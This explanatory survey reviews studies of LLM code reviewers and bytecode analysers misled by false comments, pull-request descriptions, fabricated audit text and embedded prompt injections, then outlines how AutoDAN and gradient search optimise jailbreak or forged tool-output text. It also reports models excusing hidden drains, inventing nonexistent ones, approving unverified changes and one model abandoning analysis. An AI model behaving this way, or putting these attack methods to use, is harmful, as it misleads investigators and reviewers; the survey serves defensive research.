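Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw, and prepared up to eight versions of each. The executable code was the same in every version. One version had no comments, one had accurate comments that pointed out the flaw, and one had neutral comments. The other five had misleading or adversarial comments, which were more elaborate in three of them. Eight models reviewed the programs in a total of 9,366 evaluations.

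Thornton mainly compares each model's answers on the same program without any comments and with the basic adversarial comments, which mix claims of an earlier security review with claims about protection elsewhere. This paired design prevents differences in difficulty between programs from affecting the result.

| Model | Flaws caught without comments | Flaws caught with adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
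|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Each row covers 99 or 100 programs, except Sonar Pro's, which covers 75 because of technical errors. When adversarial comments were added, the share of flaws missed changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points. A negative change means that the model missed fewer flaws.

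None of these changes is statistically significant. The test looks only at the answers that changed. If the comments make no difference, each changed answer is equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, like the toss of a coin. DeepSeek Chat had one new miss and five new catches. The chance of a split at least that uneven in six tosses, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

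Researchers usually want this number to be below 0.05 before they call a difference significant. The other seven models had higher values still.

This test could miss a small effect. If comments hid five flaws from a model and revealed none, the p-value would be 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, which is still not significant. Thornton's result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. But the table's totals across the eight models, 48 new misses and 53 new catches, make even a small general effect look doubtful.

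The table also shows a weakness in how Sun and colleagues calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of flaws caught in the clean code that the model misses when the adversarial comments are added. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 this rate would be 12 out of 53, or 23 per cent, although the model caught more flaws with the comments than without them. Thornton ran each combination once, and a weak model's answers may change between runs for reasons unrelated to the comments. A study that counted only the new misses would report some of this variation as successful attacks.

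False comments may still have caused some individual misses. With the ordinary review request, the five commercial models had 14 new misses, three of them on the same Java program, which has a flaw in a multi-step permission check. No other program had a new miss from more than one model. An attacker would need only a flaw that comments can hide, even if comments don't work on average. When the request included an instruction not to trust comments, the models had four new misses instead of 14.

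### What Thornton's test leaves out

Thornton tested the three elaborate kinds of comment on only 30 of the 100 programs, and only with the commercial models. One kind contained detailed, fabricated review records, another surrounded the flaw with long, accurate comments, and the third cited real security standards to support a false argument. These comments seemed at first to improve detection by 2 to 11 percentage points.

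That improvement came almost entirely from the choice of programs. Thornton took the first 30 in the list, which happened to include no Java, the language in which the models caught the fewest flaws. Without comments, the commercial models caught 98.0 per cent of the flaws in these 30 programs, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other 70. Adding the elaborate comments to the same 30 programs had an effect close to zero. So there is no sign that elaborate comments worked better than simple ones. However, the test used flaws that the models already caught easily, and comments are presumably less likely to make a model miss an obvious flaw.

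Thornton counted a program as caught if the model's answer contained any of a list of keywords for the flaw, so a model could score by repeating a word from the comment. Thornton checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found this in one. Thornton also did not measure false alarms, so a model that called every program flawed would have scored 100 per cent.

The study's largest omission is an adaptive attacker, who would revise the comments after seeing how a model responded. Thornton wrote them once, from general knowledge of language models. In tests on 125 real flaws of one type, adaptive comments have since defeated four vulnerability detectors in more than 90 per cent of cases. Thornton's finding therefore applies only to fixed attacks. It is also limited to short programs, since the samples were typically 15 to 60 lines long, much shorter than most real programs.

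### Misleading text and code reasoning

Fixed text can do more damage when the model has to work out exactly what code does. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models short pieces of code and asked what each piece would return for a given input. The answer depends only on the code, so a model can check any false comment by tracing the steps. Across 1,279 questions, misleading text and changes to the code's structure cut the models' accuracy by an average of 23.2 per cent in relative terms, roughly equivalent to a fall from 60 correct answers in 100 to 46.

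Structural changes, such as meaningless names and code that never runs, make up half the weight of the average. An earlier version of *CodeCrash*, from April 2025, reports the parts separately.

| Change to the code | Average drop, immediate answer | Average drop, step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes combined | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Comments that contradict the code | 24.1% | 14.9% |
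| Printed messages that contradict the code | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Comments with a plausible but wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Misleading text alone therefore did about as much harm as the headline figure indicates. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the harm but did not remove it, and it helped least with the printed messages. These messages are part of the running program, and the models tended to treat their contents as a description of what the code did when reasoning about it.

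Telling the models to ignore comments seems to have helped mainly when they could also reason through the code before answering. On the harder of the two sets of questions, when DeepSeek-V3 had to answer at once, it answered 68 per cent correctly with clean code, 40 per cent with contradictory comments, and 42 per cent with the same comments and an instruction to ignore them. When it reasoned step by step, the figures were 92, 70 and 82 per cent.

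Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before they answer. These did much better on most of the altered code. With the wrong hints, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost no more than about two percentage points, but OpenAI's o3-mini, even at its high reasoning setting, lost 13 points on one set of questions and 28 on the other.

Resisting a hint could also take more computation, because the models often used two to three times as many tokens when one was present. On four of 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these cases, Lam and colleagues found that the model reached the right answer early, identified a conflict with the comment, and then rechecked its answer repeatedly until its reasoning broke down into a single repeated word. For a program analysis agent, this would be more like an abandoned analysis than a false report.

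The effect also depends on the task. When the researchers gave the models a result and asked for an input that would produce it, the contradictory comments slightly raised average accuracy. Several inputs can be correct, and the comments happened to suggest shortcuts to one of them. The wrong hints still reduced accuracy on this task by about 20 per cent.

The experiment shows that a false statement can change a model's answer even when the code is enough to refute it. It does not measure how well an attacker can hide a security flaw. The code came from programming exercises, and the researchers wanted both to imitate the messy, outdated text found in real projects and to stress the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Thornton's models had a different task, and the large difference between the two results depends on several test conditions.

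### Descriptions of proposed changes

Comments describe code that is already in a file. A *pull request* is a proposed edit to a shared project. Its author normally submits it with a title and a description, and a reviewer, either a person or a language model, decides whether to accept it. The reviewer sees the edit as a *diff*, a list of the lines it adds and removes.

Automated reviewers usually receive the contributor's explanation of a change together with the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes how the review tool PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description into the same message as the diff and prompts the model for a verdict. CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, also includes the title and description. A malicious contributor therefore writes both the code under review and much of the information the model receives about the code's purpose.

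The description can make claims that the diff cannot settle, such as references to a discussion elsewhere or to the needs of other software. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested how much such claims matter. They reversed 150 real security fixes from public projects, which brought back the original flaws, and presented each reversed fix under 15 different misleading descriptions. Because the code for each flaw stayed the same, any differences in its results come from the description or from random variation.

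This produced 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues kept the 1,062 that at least one of two smaller models had approved, and gave them to eight review agents that could search the project and inspect its files. They asked the agents only to review each change and approve or reject it, and did not mention security.

Claims that an agent could not check were the most effective. Even a weak agent often noticed when a description mentioned tests that the pull request did not contain, but it frequently accepted a claim that somebody had already approved the change elsewhere, because it had nothing to compare the claim with. GLM-5, one of the stronger agents, did worst on claims of earlier approval. When the changes that it let through for this reason came with other descriptions, it rejected more than 80 per cent of them, so it was evidently able to find something wrong with the code.

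Agents with access to the whole project also accepted claims that they could have checked. In many cases, an agent noticed that a change removed a protection, repeated the contributor's claim that other code provided the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that code.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 described the submission as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, for instance by calling the justification fabricated, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for each of the other agents. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned deception, but it investigated more than the others and rejected many changes because the description did not match the code. It could still be persuaded by a coherent account that presented the change as ordinary maintenance.

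Melo and colleagues selected the 1,062 pull requests using two of the weaker models among the eight they tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. Every pull request had already misled at least one of these two, so their scores are bound to look poor. A rejection also doesn't prove that the agent understood the danger. For use-after-free memory errors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the security flaw as their reason in only 30 and 20 per cent of cases. The study used only fixed attacks, and each agent reviewed each pull request once.

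### Descriptions revised in response to the reviewer

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues studied the adaptive case in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (2026). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. They published a first version in March and a much larger one in October.

Part of the work measures this bias directly by putting the false claim in the reviewer's own request. The researchers gave models files with known flaws, and the repaired versions of those files, under five requests that ranged from saying a flaw was present to saying there was none. The October version covers six models and 14,910 queries, up from four models and 9,940 queries in March. An attacker does not normally write the reviewer's request, so this part shows how suggestible the models are, not how well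 an injection works.

The raw counts from March overstate how much a false claim in the request reduced correct findings. GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of 247 flawed files after a neutral request, but only nine when the request said that the code was free of the flaw. However, after the neutral request it also flagged 242 of the 250 repaired files, so it was flagging almost everything. When the researchers checked its answers by hand, it had identified the real flaw in 31 per cent of the flawed files after the neutral request and in 3 per cent after the misleading one. The loss of correct findings was therefore about 28 percentage points, compared with 93.5 in the raw counts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least affected model, the loss was 16 points in the raw counts and about 4 after the same check.

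The other part concerns pull requests that each reversed a real security fix, as in *SEVRA-BENCH*. The October version uses 33 vulnerabilities from 20 projects and two automated reviewers, with Claude Code examining 17 of the changes and CodeRabbit 16. The attacker could revise the description after seeing the reviewer's response. Mitropoulos and colleagues consider this realistic because open projects often publish the instructions they give their reviewing agents.

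The reviewers accepted 32 of the 33 changes, 15 with the first misleading description and 17 only after revision. They had accepted four of the 33 without any misleading text. Of the 29 changes they had rejected in that neutral form, the attack succeeded on at least 28, or 97 per cent.

The researchers checked in two ways whether the attacker could have succeeded by luck after enough attempts. First, they submitted each of the 29 rejected changes ten more times in its neutral form. Claude Code accepted 7 of 160 such submissions (4 per cent), and CodeRabbit 11 of 130 (8 per cent). Second, for each of the 17 changes that had needed revision, they produced ten new misleading descriptions without using the reviewer's responses. Claude Code accepted 13 of 90 and CodeRabbit 3 of 80, but none of the accepted submissions passed all five repeat reviews. The reviewer's responses therefore helped the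 attacker in a way that more attempts alone did not.

This is a much stronger result than the one in the March version, which tested Claude Code on the same number of vulnerabilities (17, from ten projects) and allowed fewer revisions. That version reported success in 15 cases (88 per cent), counting unclear recommendations as well as approvals. It also tested GitHub Copilot with fixed descriptions on 34 changes, chosen because all four models in the first part had missed the flaws when told that the code was safe. Copilot approved six and gave unclear advice on another six, which the researchers combined into a success rate of 35 per cent. The gap between the two rates does not show how much revision helped, because the reviewers, the flaws and the descriptions all differed.

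### Removing the description

The misleading text is separate from the code that runs, so a project can withhold it from the reviewer. The October version tests removing the pull request's description, the comments in the code, and the commit message (the note a programmer attaches when saving an edit).

| Text removed before the review | Changes accepted by Claude Code (of 17) | Changes accepted by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
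|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| No misleading text to begin with | 1 | 3 |

Removing only the description helped Claude Code a good deal, but CodeRabbit still accepted 11 of its 16 changes. The commit message and the comments could make the same false claims about the edit, and either one was sometimes enough for CodeRabbit to accept it. With the description, commit message and comments all removed, the reviewers accepted only the four changes that they also accepted without misleading text. They failed to recognise the flaw in those four, so no filter for adversarial text would correct the errors.

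The March version had relied partly on instructions to ignore text. When the researchers removed the description and told Claude Code to disregard the commit message and other accompanying text, it caught 16 of the 17 flaws, but some of its reviews still referred to that text. Telling Copilot to consider only the code restored detection in all 12 cases. Removing the text, as in the October version, is a better test because it does not depend on whether the model follows an instruction.

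These figures do not measure the drawbacks of removing descriptions and comments. Reviewers use descriptions to understand what an honest contributor is trying to do, and in a separate experiment on defences, Thornton found that removing comments made one of the models worse at finding flaws. A project could keep the description for human reviewers and withhold it only from the model that looks for security flaws. For contributors a project has no reason to trust, Mitropoulos and colleagues would rely on people to do the security reviews. They did not test human reviewers, but they thought their misleading pull requests would have made one suspicious.

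The attacker in these tests also revised the text for a reviewer that could read all of it. An attacker who expected a project to remove descriptions and comments would have to put the false claim elsewhere. Mitropoulos and colleagues mention names in the code as one option, since a function's name can suggest that it makes input safe when it does not. They propose replacing such names with neutral ones before the review, but their removal tests left the names in place.

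## Misleading text in bytecode without source code

The reviewers in those pull-request tests could still read the source code once the misleading text was gone. An investigator of a blockchain program often has only bytecode, in which the only readable words may be a handful of strings written by the program's author.

### Smart contracts and unpublished source code

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital money and pay it out according to its code, which normally nobody can change once the contract is live. Developers on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such programs, usually write contracts in Solidity and compile them to bytecode. Ethereum's documentation page *Compiling smart contracts* shows a contract that only returns the word "Hello", whose few short lines of source compile to a long series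 of instructions that move numbers around.

Anyone can download a contract's bytecode, but publishing the source is voluntary. Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* explains how a service can compile the published source and compare the result with the bytecode on the blockchain. *Decompiling Smart Contracts with a Large Language Model* (David, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ethereum had 78,047,845 contracts in May 2025, of which only 767,520, just under 1 per cent, had published source code. The paper adds that attackers take advantage of this by withholding the source of contracts built to steal.

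The count somewhat exaggerates how much code is hidden. *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) found that about 17 per cent of a random sample of deployed contracts, with duplicates removed, were tiny programs that do little except pass requests to another contract.

Like other compiled programs, a smart contract loses most of its names in compilation but keeps the strings it uses. The compiler replaces each public function's name with a four-byte code, called a selector, calculated from the name and input types.

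Investigators use language models to analyse bytecode because few investigators can read it. *AI in Crypto Crime Investigations*, a post by TRM Labs about its own blockchain analysis software, describes AI-written contract summaries that let an investigator judge whether a contract behaves like an exchange or a scam without asking a developer. The post also recommends that a person review AI output before any enforcement action.

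The obvious suspect behind a contract built to steal deposits is whoever put it on the blockchain. If a model wrongly describes the contract as legitimate software that somebody hacked, the police may look for an outside attacker who does not exist.

### Schefold's contracts and controls

The main evidence on this problem comes from *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026), a study by an investigator at a German state police office, presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026. It covers 22 models from seven providers, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each model received the bytecode of 13 purpose-built contracts five times under each of six prompts. Of the 8,580 planned runs, 8,528 gave an answer usable in the analysis.

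Eleven of the contracts contain what Schefold calls a drain, a hidden or open way for a privileged party to withdraw everyone's deposits. Nine of these contracts are deceptive, and the other two are controls, along with two harmless contracts.

The two controls with a drain, Honest Vault and Silent Vault, work the same way and differ only in their descriptive strings. Honest Vault has truthful, informative wording, and Silent Vault has generic error messages. The models found the drain in 49.8 per cent of runs on Honest Vault and 32.1 per cent on Silent Vault, so the wording alone made a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

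This comparison shows that models treat strings as evidence about code they have trouble reading, which an attacker would exploit. It does not measure deception, because the words in Honest Vault are true. Models also rely on names in source code. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) replaced names that hinted at the flaw in a set of Solidity test contracts. Across 15 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed contracts caught and the share of sound ones cleared) fell by about 8 points. Many of the original names came close to naming the flaw, so the loss on ordinary code would probably be smaller.

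The harmless controls test whether a model warns about every contract. One is an ordinary token. The other, Fortress Vault, closely resembles one of the deceptive contracts. It has the same general design and an owner-only function with the same name, but this function moves no money out. A model that reports a drain in both Fortress Vault and the deceptive contract has not understood either of them.

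### The overall result

The models found the drain in 21.0 per cent of runs on the deceptive contracts, compared with 41.0 per cent on Honest Vault and Silent Vault combined. The difference is 20.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17.2 to 22.8.

How much of this difference can be attributed to deception depends on the baseline, because the 41.0 per cent is an average of two quite different results. The gap would be 28.8 points against Honest Vault alone and 11.1 points against Silent Vault alone. Silent Vault is arguably the more realistic comparison, since a thief is unlikely to label a drain truthfully.

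The average also includes several models that could hardly read bytecode, so their scores had little room to fall. Without the four weakest models, the gap grows to 24.3 points. Only five of the 22 models found the drain in more than half of their runs on deceptive contracts: Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, each with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Claude Opus with extended reasoning did best, at 75.6 per cent.

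Even when the models missed the drain, they usually did not call the contract safe. Where Schefold could extract a risk rating, the models rated deceptive contracts at 3 or more out of 5 in 83.3 per cent of answers, slightly below the 89.8 per cent for the controls with a drain. But they also rated the harmless Fortress Vault that high in 69.3 per cent of answers. An investigator therefore learns very little from a general warning, and a report is useful only if it identifies how the money leaves the contract.

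### Strings, instructions and structure

Of the nine deceptive contracts, some contain false statements, two contain instructions for the model, and the rest hide the drain in the structure of the code. Each row below covers up to 660 runs.

| Contract | Form of deception | Described the drain | Described it but called it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| HV-3b | Fabricated audit report, plus structural camouflage | 49.4% | 31.1% |
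| HV-1 | False statement that the owner cannot take deposits | 26.1% | 1.5% |
| HV-PI | Embedded instruction posing as a system message | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| HV-PI2 | Embedded instruction posing as a user's remark | 28.4% | 0.1% |
| HV-5 | Structural camouflage | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| HV-4c | Structural camouflage | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| HV-6 | Structural camouflage | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| HV-3 | Structural camouflage | 3.5% | 0.6% |
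| HV-4b | Structural camouflage | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The third column counts every answer that described the real drain, including those that then excused it. By this measure, the models found the drain in 37.7 per cent of runs on the two contracts with false statements, 29.3 per cent on the two with embedded instructions, and 11.1 per cent on the five with structural camouflage alone.

HV-1 is the clearest test of a false statement because its drain is otherwise visible in the code. However, Schefold assembled this contract by hand, and its drain cannot take money out of a standard token. Excluding HV-1 changes the overall gap only slightly, from 20.0 to 20.6 points.

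The two contracts with embedded instructions are the closest to prompt injection in the usual sense. HV-PI contains a fake system message claiming that a respected organisation has verified the contract. HV-PI2 contains a casual request, as if from the analyst, for the model to look at a different, harmless contract. Both use the same kind of drain as Honest Vault and Silent Vault. Their results are about 20 points below Honest Vault's 49.8 per cent, but only 2 to 4 points below Silent Vault's 32.1 per cent. The instructions may therefore have lowered the results much less than the comparison with Honest Vault suggests, depending on how much helpful wording the two contracts would have had without them.

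Obedience does not seem to explain most of the failures. The graders marked 656 answers about these two contracts as simply missing the drain. In 292 of them (44.5 per cent), the model quoted the embedded text or identified it as an attempt at manipulation. Schefold thinks the text used up attention that the model needed for the code. That is possible, but the models also missed the drain in about two-thirds of runs on Silent Vault, where there was nothing to distract them.

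Grok 4 refused to continue in 23 of its 60 runs on these two contracts, according to Schefold's count, which includes refusals that the software had overlooked. The model identified the embedded text as hostile but treated it as a threat to itself, when an investigator would have wanted the text reported as evidence. The text was apparently meant to produce a false report, but in these runs it led the model to abandon the analysis.

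Structural camouflage had the largest effect. In these contracts, a model has to follow money and control through several parts of the program, and no single part makes the purpose obvious. The models found the drain in only 2 to 4 per cent of runs on the two hardest contracts. These contracts contain no misleading text, so the result reflects how well the models read bytecode, not how they respond to adversarial text. It also shows that removing every string from a contract would not make the models reliable.

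### Rationalization

HV-3b uses the same camouflage as HV-3, one of the two hardest contracts, and adds about 4 kilobytes of invented audit documents. These include a false endorsement from a well-known audit firm and a technical explanation that presents the drain as routine accounting. Adding the documents raised the share of answers that described the drain from 3.5 to 49.4 per cent. The technical explanation gave the models a plain-language description of code that they had mostly failed to understand.

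In many answers, the model then accepted the explanation. One answer correctly reported that a function sets every depositor's balance to zero and sends the total to another address. But it also accepted the claim that new deposits would refill the balances, called the reference to an audit "consistent with a legitimate project", and rated the risk at 2 out of 5. Another answer described the same transfer but treated it as theft and rated the risk at 5.

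In the first kind of answer, which Schefold calls *rationalization*, the model describes the hidden withdrawal correctly but calls it harmless. For an investigator, this may be worse than an answer that overlooks the withdrawal, because it reads as though somebody has checked and cleared the suspicious function. Six other models rated how convincing the answers were before they knew the truth. On a four-point scale, rationalizations scored 3.36 and answers that overlooked the withdrawal scored 2.96. But the sample had only 50 answers, seven of them rationalizations, and no human investigators took part.

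Keyword scoring of the kind Thornton used would count these answers as successes, since they mention the right mechanism. Schefold also counts them as detections in the main results, reasoning that the model found the drain and erred only in judging it. Counting them as misses would widen the overall gap from 20.0 to 23.9 points and leave correct warnings in 18.3 per cent of HV-3b runs. That is still more than the roughly 3 per cent for HV-3, so the false documents led some models to find the drain and others to treat the code as safe.

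The frequency of rationalization is less certain than the table implies. The main grading model identified 84 cases on HV-3b, or 12.7 per cent of runs. The other 121 come from a rule that let a second model, Gemini Flash, overrule a verdict of "missed". Schefold adopted the rule because Gemini Flash had recognised six of the rationalizations in a hand-labelled sample, but the sample contained only seven, and Gemini Flash was the less accurate grader overall. If those 121 answers were ordinary misses, the models described the drain in 31 per cent of runs on HV-3b, not 49 per cent.

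Schefold also found that answers excusing a drain used the word "transparent" almost 20 times as often as those raising the strongest alarm, and "disclosed" more than five times as often. This fits the idea that the models trusted the documents. The answers excusing a drain also used "benign" seven times as often, but this is weaker evidence, because an answer that calls something harmless would naturally use that word.

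HV-5 and HV-6 contain no false documents, but the models still excused the drain in a few answers because the code looked well organised or because they saw no function for changing a setting. This happened in less than 3 per cent of runs on either contract.

Weaker models do this too. Of the 84 cases that the main grader identified, 63 came from models other than Claude and GPT-5.2. The strongest models more often than the others used the false documents to find the drain and then warned about it. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus's rate of correct warnings was 90 percentage points higher on HV-3b than on HV-3.

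### Telling models to ignore embedded text

Two of the six prompts included an instruction to ignore any instructions in the bytecode and to analyse all of it. Each had a counterpart without it. Adding the instruction changed detection on the deceptive contracts by −0.1 percentage points in one pair and +1.2 in the other. It did not help on HV-PI or HV-PI2 either, where it should have mattered most.

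This is less surprising given how often the models recognised the embedded text but still missed the drain. An instruction to disregard a false message doesn't help a model trace where the money goes. It also doesn't cover false statements that contain no instruction, such as the audit report in HV-3b.

The instruction's effect varied by model. In one pair of prompts, it raised one model's detection rate by 12.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 13.3. Schefold concludes that such instructions can make a model's behaviour less stable. But each model gave about 45 answers on the deceptive contracts under each prompt, so a change of 13.3 points is six answers. Among 22 models, one or two changes of this size could easily occur by chance.

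Other changes to the prompt did little more, with detection ranging from 19.4 to 22.6 per cent across all six prompts. A prompt with a checklist of specific points to check did somewhat better on the contracts with embedded instructions and on some of the hardest camouflage, and it nearly eliminated rationalization on HV-3b. But because the models had to name something specific, they often made it up. With this prompt, 45 of the 110 answers about HV-3b described a drain that did not exist, compared with between two and nine for each of the other prompts.

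### The lack of tools and source code

The models in this study saw raw bytecode, had no tools, and gave a single answer, and Schefold limits the conclusion to these conditions. Models did much better with source code in a smaller test, in which eight models examined eight of the contracts in both forms. They found the drain in 100 of 240 runs (41.7 per cent) with bytecode and in 235 of 240 (97.9 per cent) with source code. With source code, they found the drain in HV-3b in all 40 runs, although five of those answers rated the danger too low, and they raised only one false alarm in 40 runs on Fortress Vault.

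So the models could recognise these drains when they could read the code. This helps explain why false text did more harm here than in Thornton's test, where the models had source code to check the comments against.

If the source code is unpublished, an investigator could give the model a decompiler, but it is unclear how much this would help. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave three agents tools that included a decompiler and tested them on 341 ordinary vulnerable contracts. The agents identified the full cause of the flaw in only 7 to 13 per cent of the contracts from bytecode alone, compared with 14 to 32 per cent with source code. Those flaws were accidental and the task was different, so the figures do not predict how well an agent would do on a deliberate drain.

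Using a language model as the decompiler can introduce errors. Qin and colleagues asked models to turn the bytecode of 600 real contracts back into Solidity, with one chance to repair code that failed to compile. The best result was 42 contracts in which every public function behaved like the original in all tests. A partly wrong reconstruction may still reveal code that drains funds, but it could also omit that code.

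A more promising approach is to work out where money can flow and what the code does before consulting the model. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns bytecode into short explanations of behaviour and asks the model the same question several times to measure its uncertainty. The system looks for contracts that attack other contracts. Schefold did not test it on the 13 contracts in the study. Slither and Mythril, established analysis tools that search for known types of flaw, found none of the drains, because each operation in a drain is legitimate on its own.

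### Grading and the choice of contracts

Language models graded nearly all of the 8,528 answers. The main grader, DeepSeek Reasoner, was also one of the models under test. It received a description of what each contract really does and sorted the answers into six categories. One human expert labelled 50 answers, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed with the expert on 35. The expert's sample deliberately included many answers on which the graders had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher. The 2 to 4 per cent figures come from HV-3 and HV-4b, where the grading models agreed with one another least.

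The size of the gap depends on the grading method. A simple majority vote among the grading models would have given a gap of 28.0 points instead of 20.0. Two measurements that needed no grader showed smaller differences in the same direction. The share of answers that named the drain's exact selector fell from 51.9 per cent on the controls to 40.5 per cent on the deceptive contracts, and the share with a risk rating of at least 3 fell by 6.5 points. A model can list a selector without understanding the function, so these checks are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

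The small number of contracts is a more serious limitation. The confidence interval of 17.2 to 22.8 points covers the variation expected from rerunning the same 13 contracts, not from choosing different ones. The effect was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11) in an analysis that allowed for differences between contracts, because only two of the controls contain a drain.

Schefold also developed the deceptive contracts with help from Claude Opus and tested them on it, revising the design after seeing which signs of danger the model had detected. Claude Opus still did best, even though the contracts were designed to mislead it. A set developed against another model might have produced a different ranking.

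To check for this bias, Schefold had Grok write two more contracts with drains and tested 20 of the models on them with one prompt. The models found the drains in 44 and 37 per cent of runs. Both figures are within the range for the original deceptive contracts under the same conditions. But they are also close to the 41.0 per cent for the non-deceptive controls, so they offer little independent evidence that deception lowers detection.

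None of the nine contracts has ever been on a public blockchain. Real scams do disguise how they move money, and *Understanding and Characterizing Obfuscated Funds Transfers in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) examined 1.03 million contracts for such techniques. But there is no labelled collection of real contracts written to mislead an analyst. The 21.0 per cent therefore applies only to these nine contracts and to models from early 2026, and is not an estimate of how many thefts an investigator's model would miss.

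## Search methods taken from jailbreak research

Schefold revised the deceptive contracts by hand after seeing which signs of danger a model had detected. Software can automate this kind of revision if it can score each candidate text and generate new candidates from the best ones. AutoDAN and greedy coordinate gradient search both do this. Researchers published both methods in 2023 as ways to find jailbreaks, and others have since adapted them to make models describe programs incorrectly.

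### Scoring a candidate text

These methods treat finding adversarial text as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the highest-scoring text that fits in the carrier. Trying every possible text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ different strings of just ten tokens.

The simplest score would be 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it does not. But almost every early candidate would score 0, and the search could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Both methods therefore use a score that changes gradually. The attacker first writes down a *target response*, the answer that the model should give. The attacker can then read off the probability that the model gives to each token of this response, given the input and the target tokens before it. For an input x and target tokens t₁ to tₖ, the score is

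log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₖ | x, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Suppose that the target response has three tokens. With one candidate text in the input, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. With another, it gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the scores are

−0.693 − 0.916 − 0.105 ≈ −1.71

−1.609 − 2.303 − 0.105 ≈ −4.02

The first text is better because its score is closer to zero. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same ranking, because the model would produce the exact target response 18 per cent of the time with the first text and 1.8 per cent with the second. Logarithms are more convenient because the product for a response of several hundred tokens would be extremely small.

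Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this score for jailbreaks. Their target response was only the opening words of a compliant answer. A complete answer would be too specific, since there are many ways to comply with a request, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. A false report about a program needs a longer target that includes the false claim, because the report's opening words could also introduce a true report.

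### AutoDAN

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, search with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. The name refers to "Do Anything Now", a handwritten jailbreak that chatbot users had passed around. (Another 2023 paper uses the name AutoDAN for a different method, and that is the one Sun and colleagues cite.)

The algorithm works on a *population* of candidate prompts. A language model creates the candidates by taking a handwritten jailbreak that has worked before and rewriting it in many different ways.

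In each round, the algorithm calculates the *fitness* of every candidate, using the score described above. It then chooses which candidates contribute to the next round, a step called *selection*. The fittest few go through unchanged, so the best score in the population never gets worse. The algorithm draws the others at random, favouring fitter ones. Some weaker candidates survive this draw, which helps to keep the population varied.

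*Recombination* exchanges sentences between two of the selected prompts. If one has an effective opening and the other an effective ending, a new prompt may get both. *Mutation* then uses a language model to rephrase some of the results, which introduces wording that neither original prompt contained. The rounds continue until the target model's response contains none of the usual refusal phrases, or until the search reaches its limit.

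Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words. Against Llama 2, the handwritten prompt succeeded on 2.3 per cent of the requests and the best version of AutoDAN on 60.8 per cent. Against Vicuna, which was easier to jailbreak, the figures were 34.2 and 97.7 per cent. These models are now three years old, and the results matter mainly as evidence that a search can greatly improve on its starting text.

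The absence of refusal words is a crude test of success, since an off-topic answer also passes. A stricter check made little difference to AutoDAN's results. When a language model judged whether each response answered the request, the success rates were 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 and 91.7 per cent for Vicuna. But *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that for gradient-based attacks, simple text matching gave much higher success rates than a language model's judgement of the same responses.

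### Searching within an agent's conversation

Crawford and colleagues adapted AutoDAN to write the forged tool output in the hello-world program. The search changes only the two remarks around the false decompiler result.

In AutoDAN's original setting, the input is little more than the jailbreak and the harmful request. An agent encounters the forged record in the middle of a long conversation, where wording that works alone may fail. Crawford and colleagues therefore calculate the fitness with the full conversation as the input x, including the harness's standing instructions and the real program's code. Crawford and McClure explain that the target response is the report the agent writes when it analyses the target program itself.

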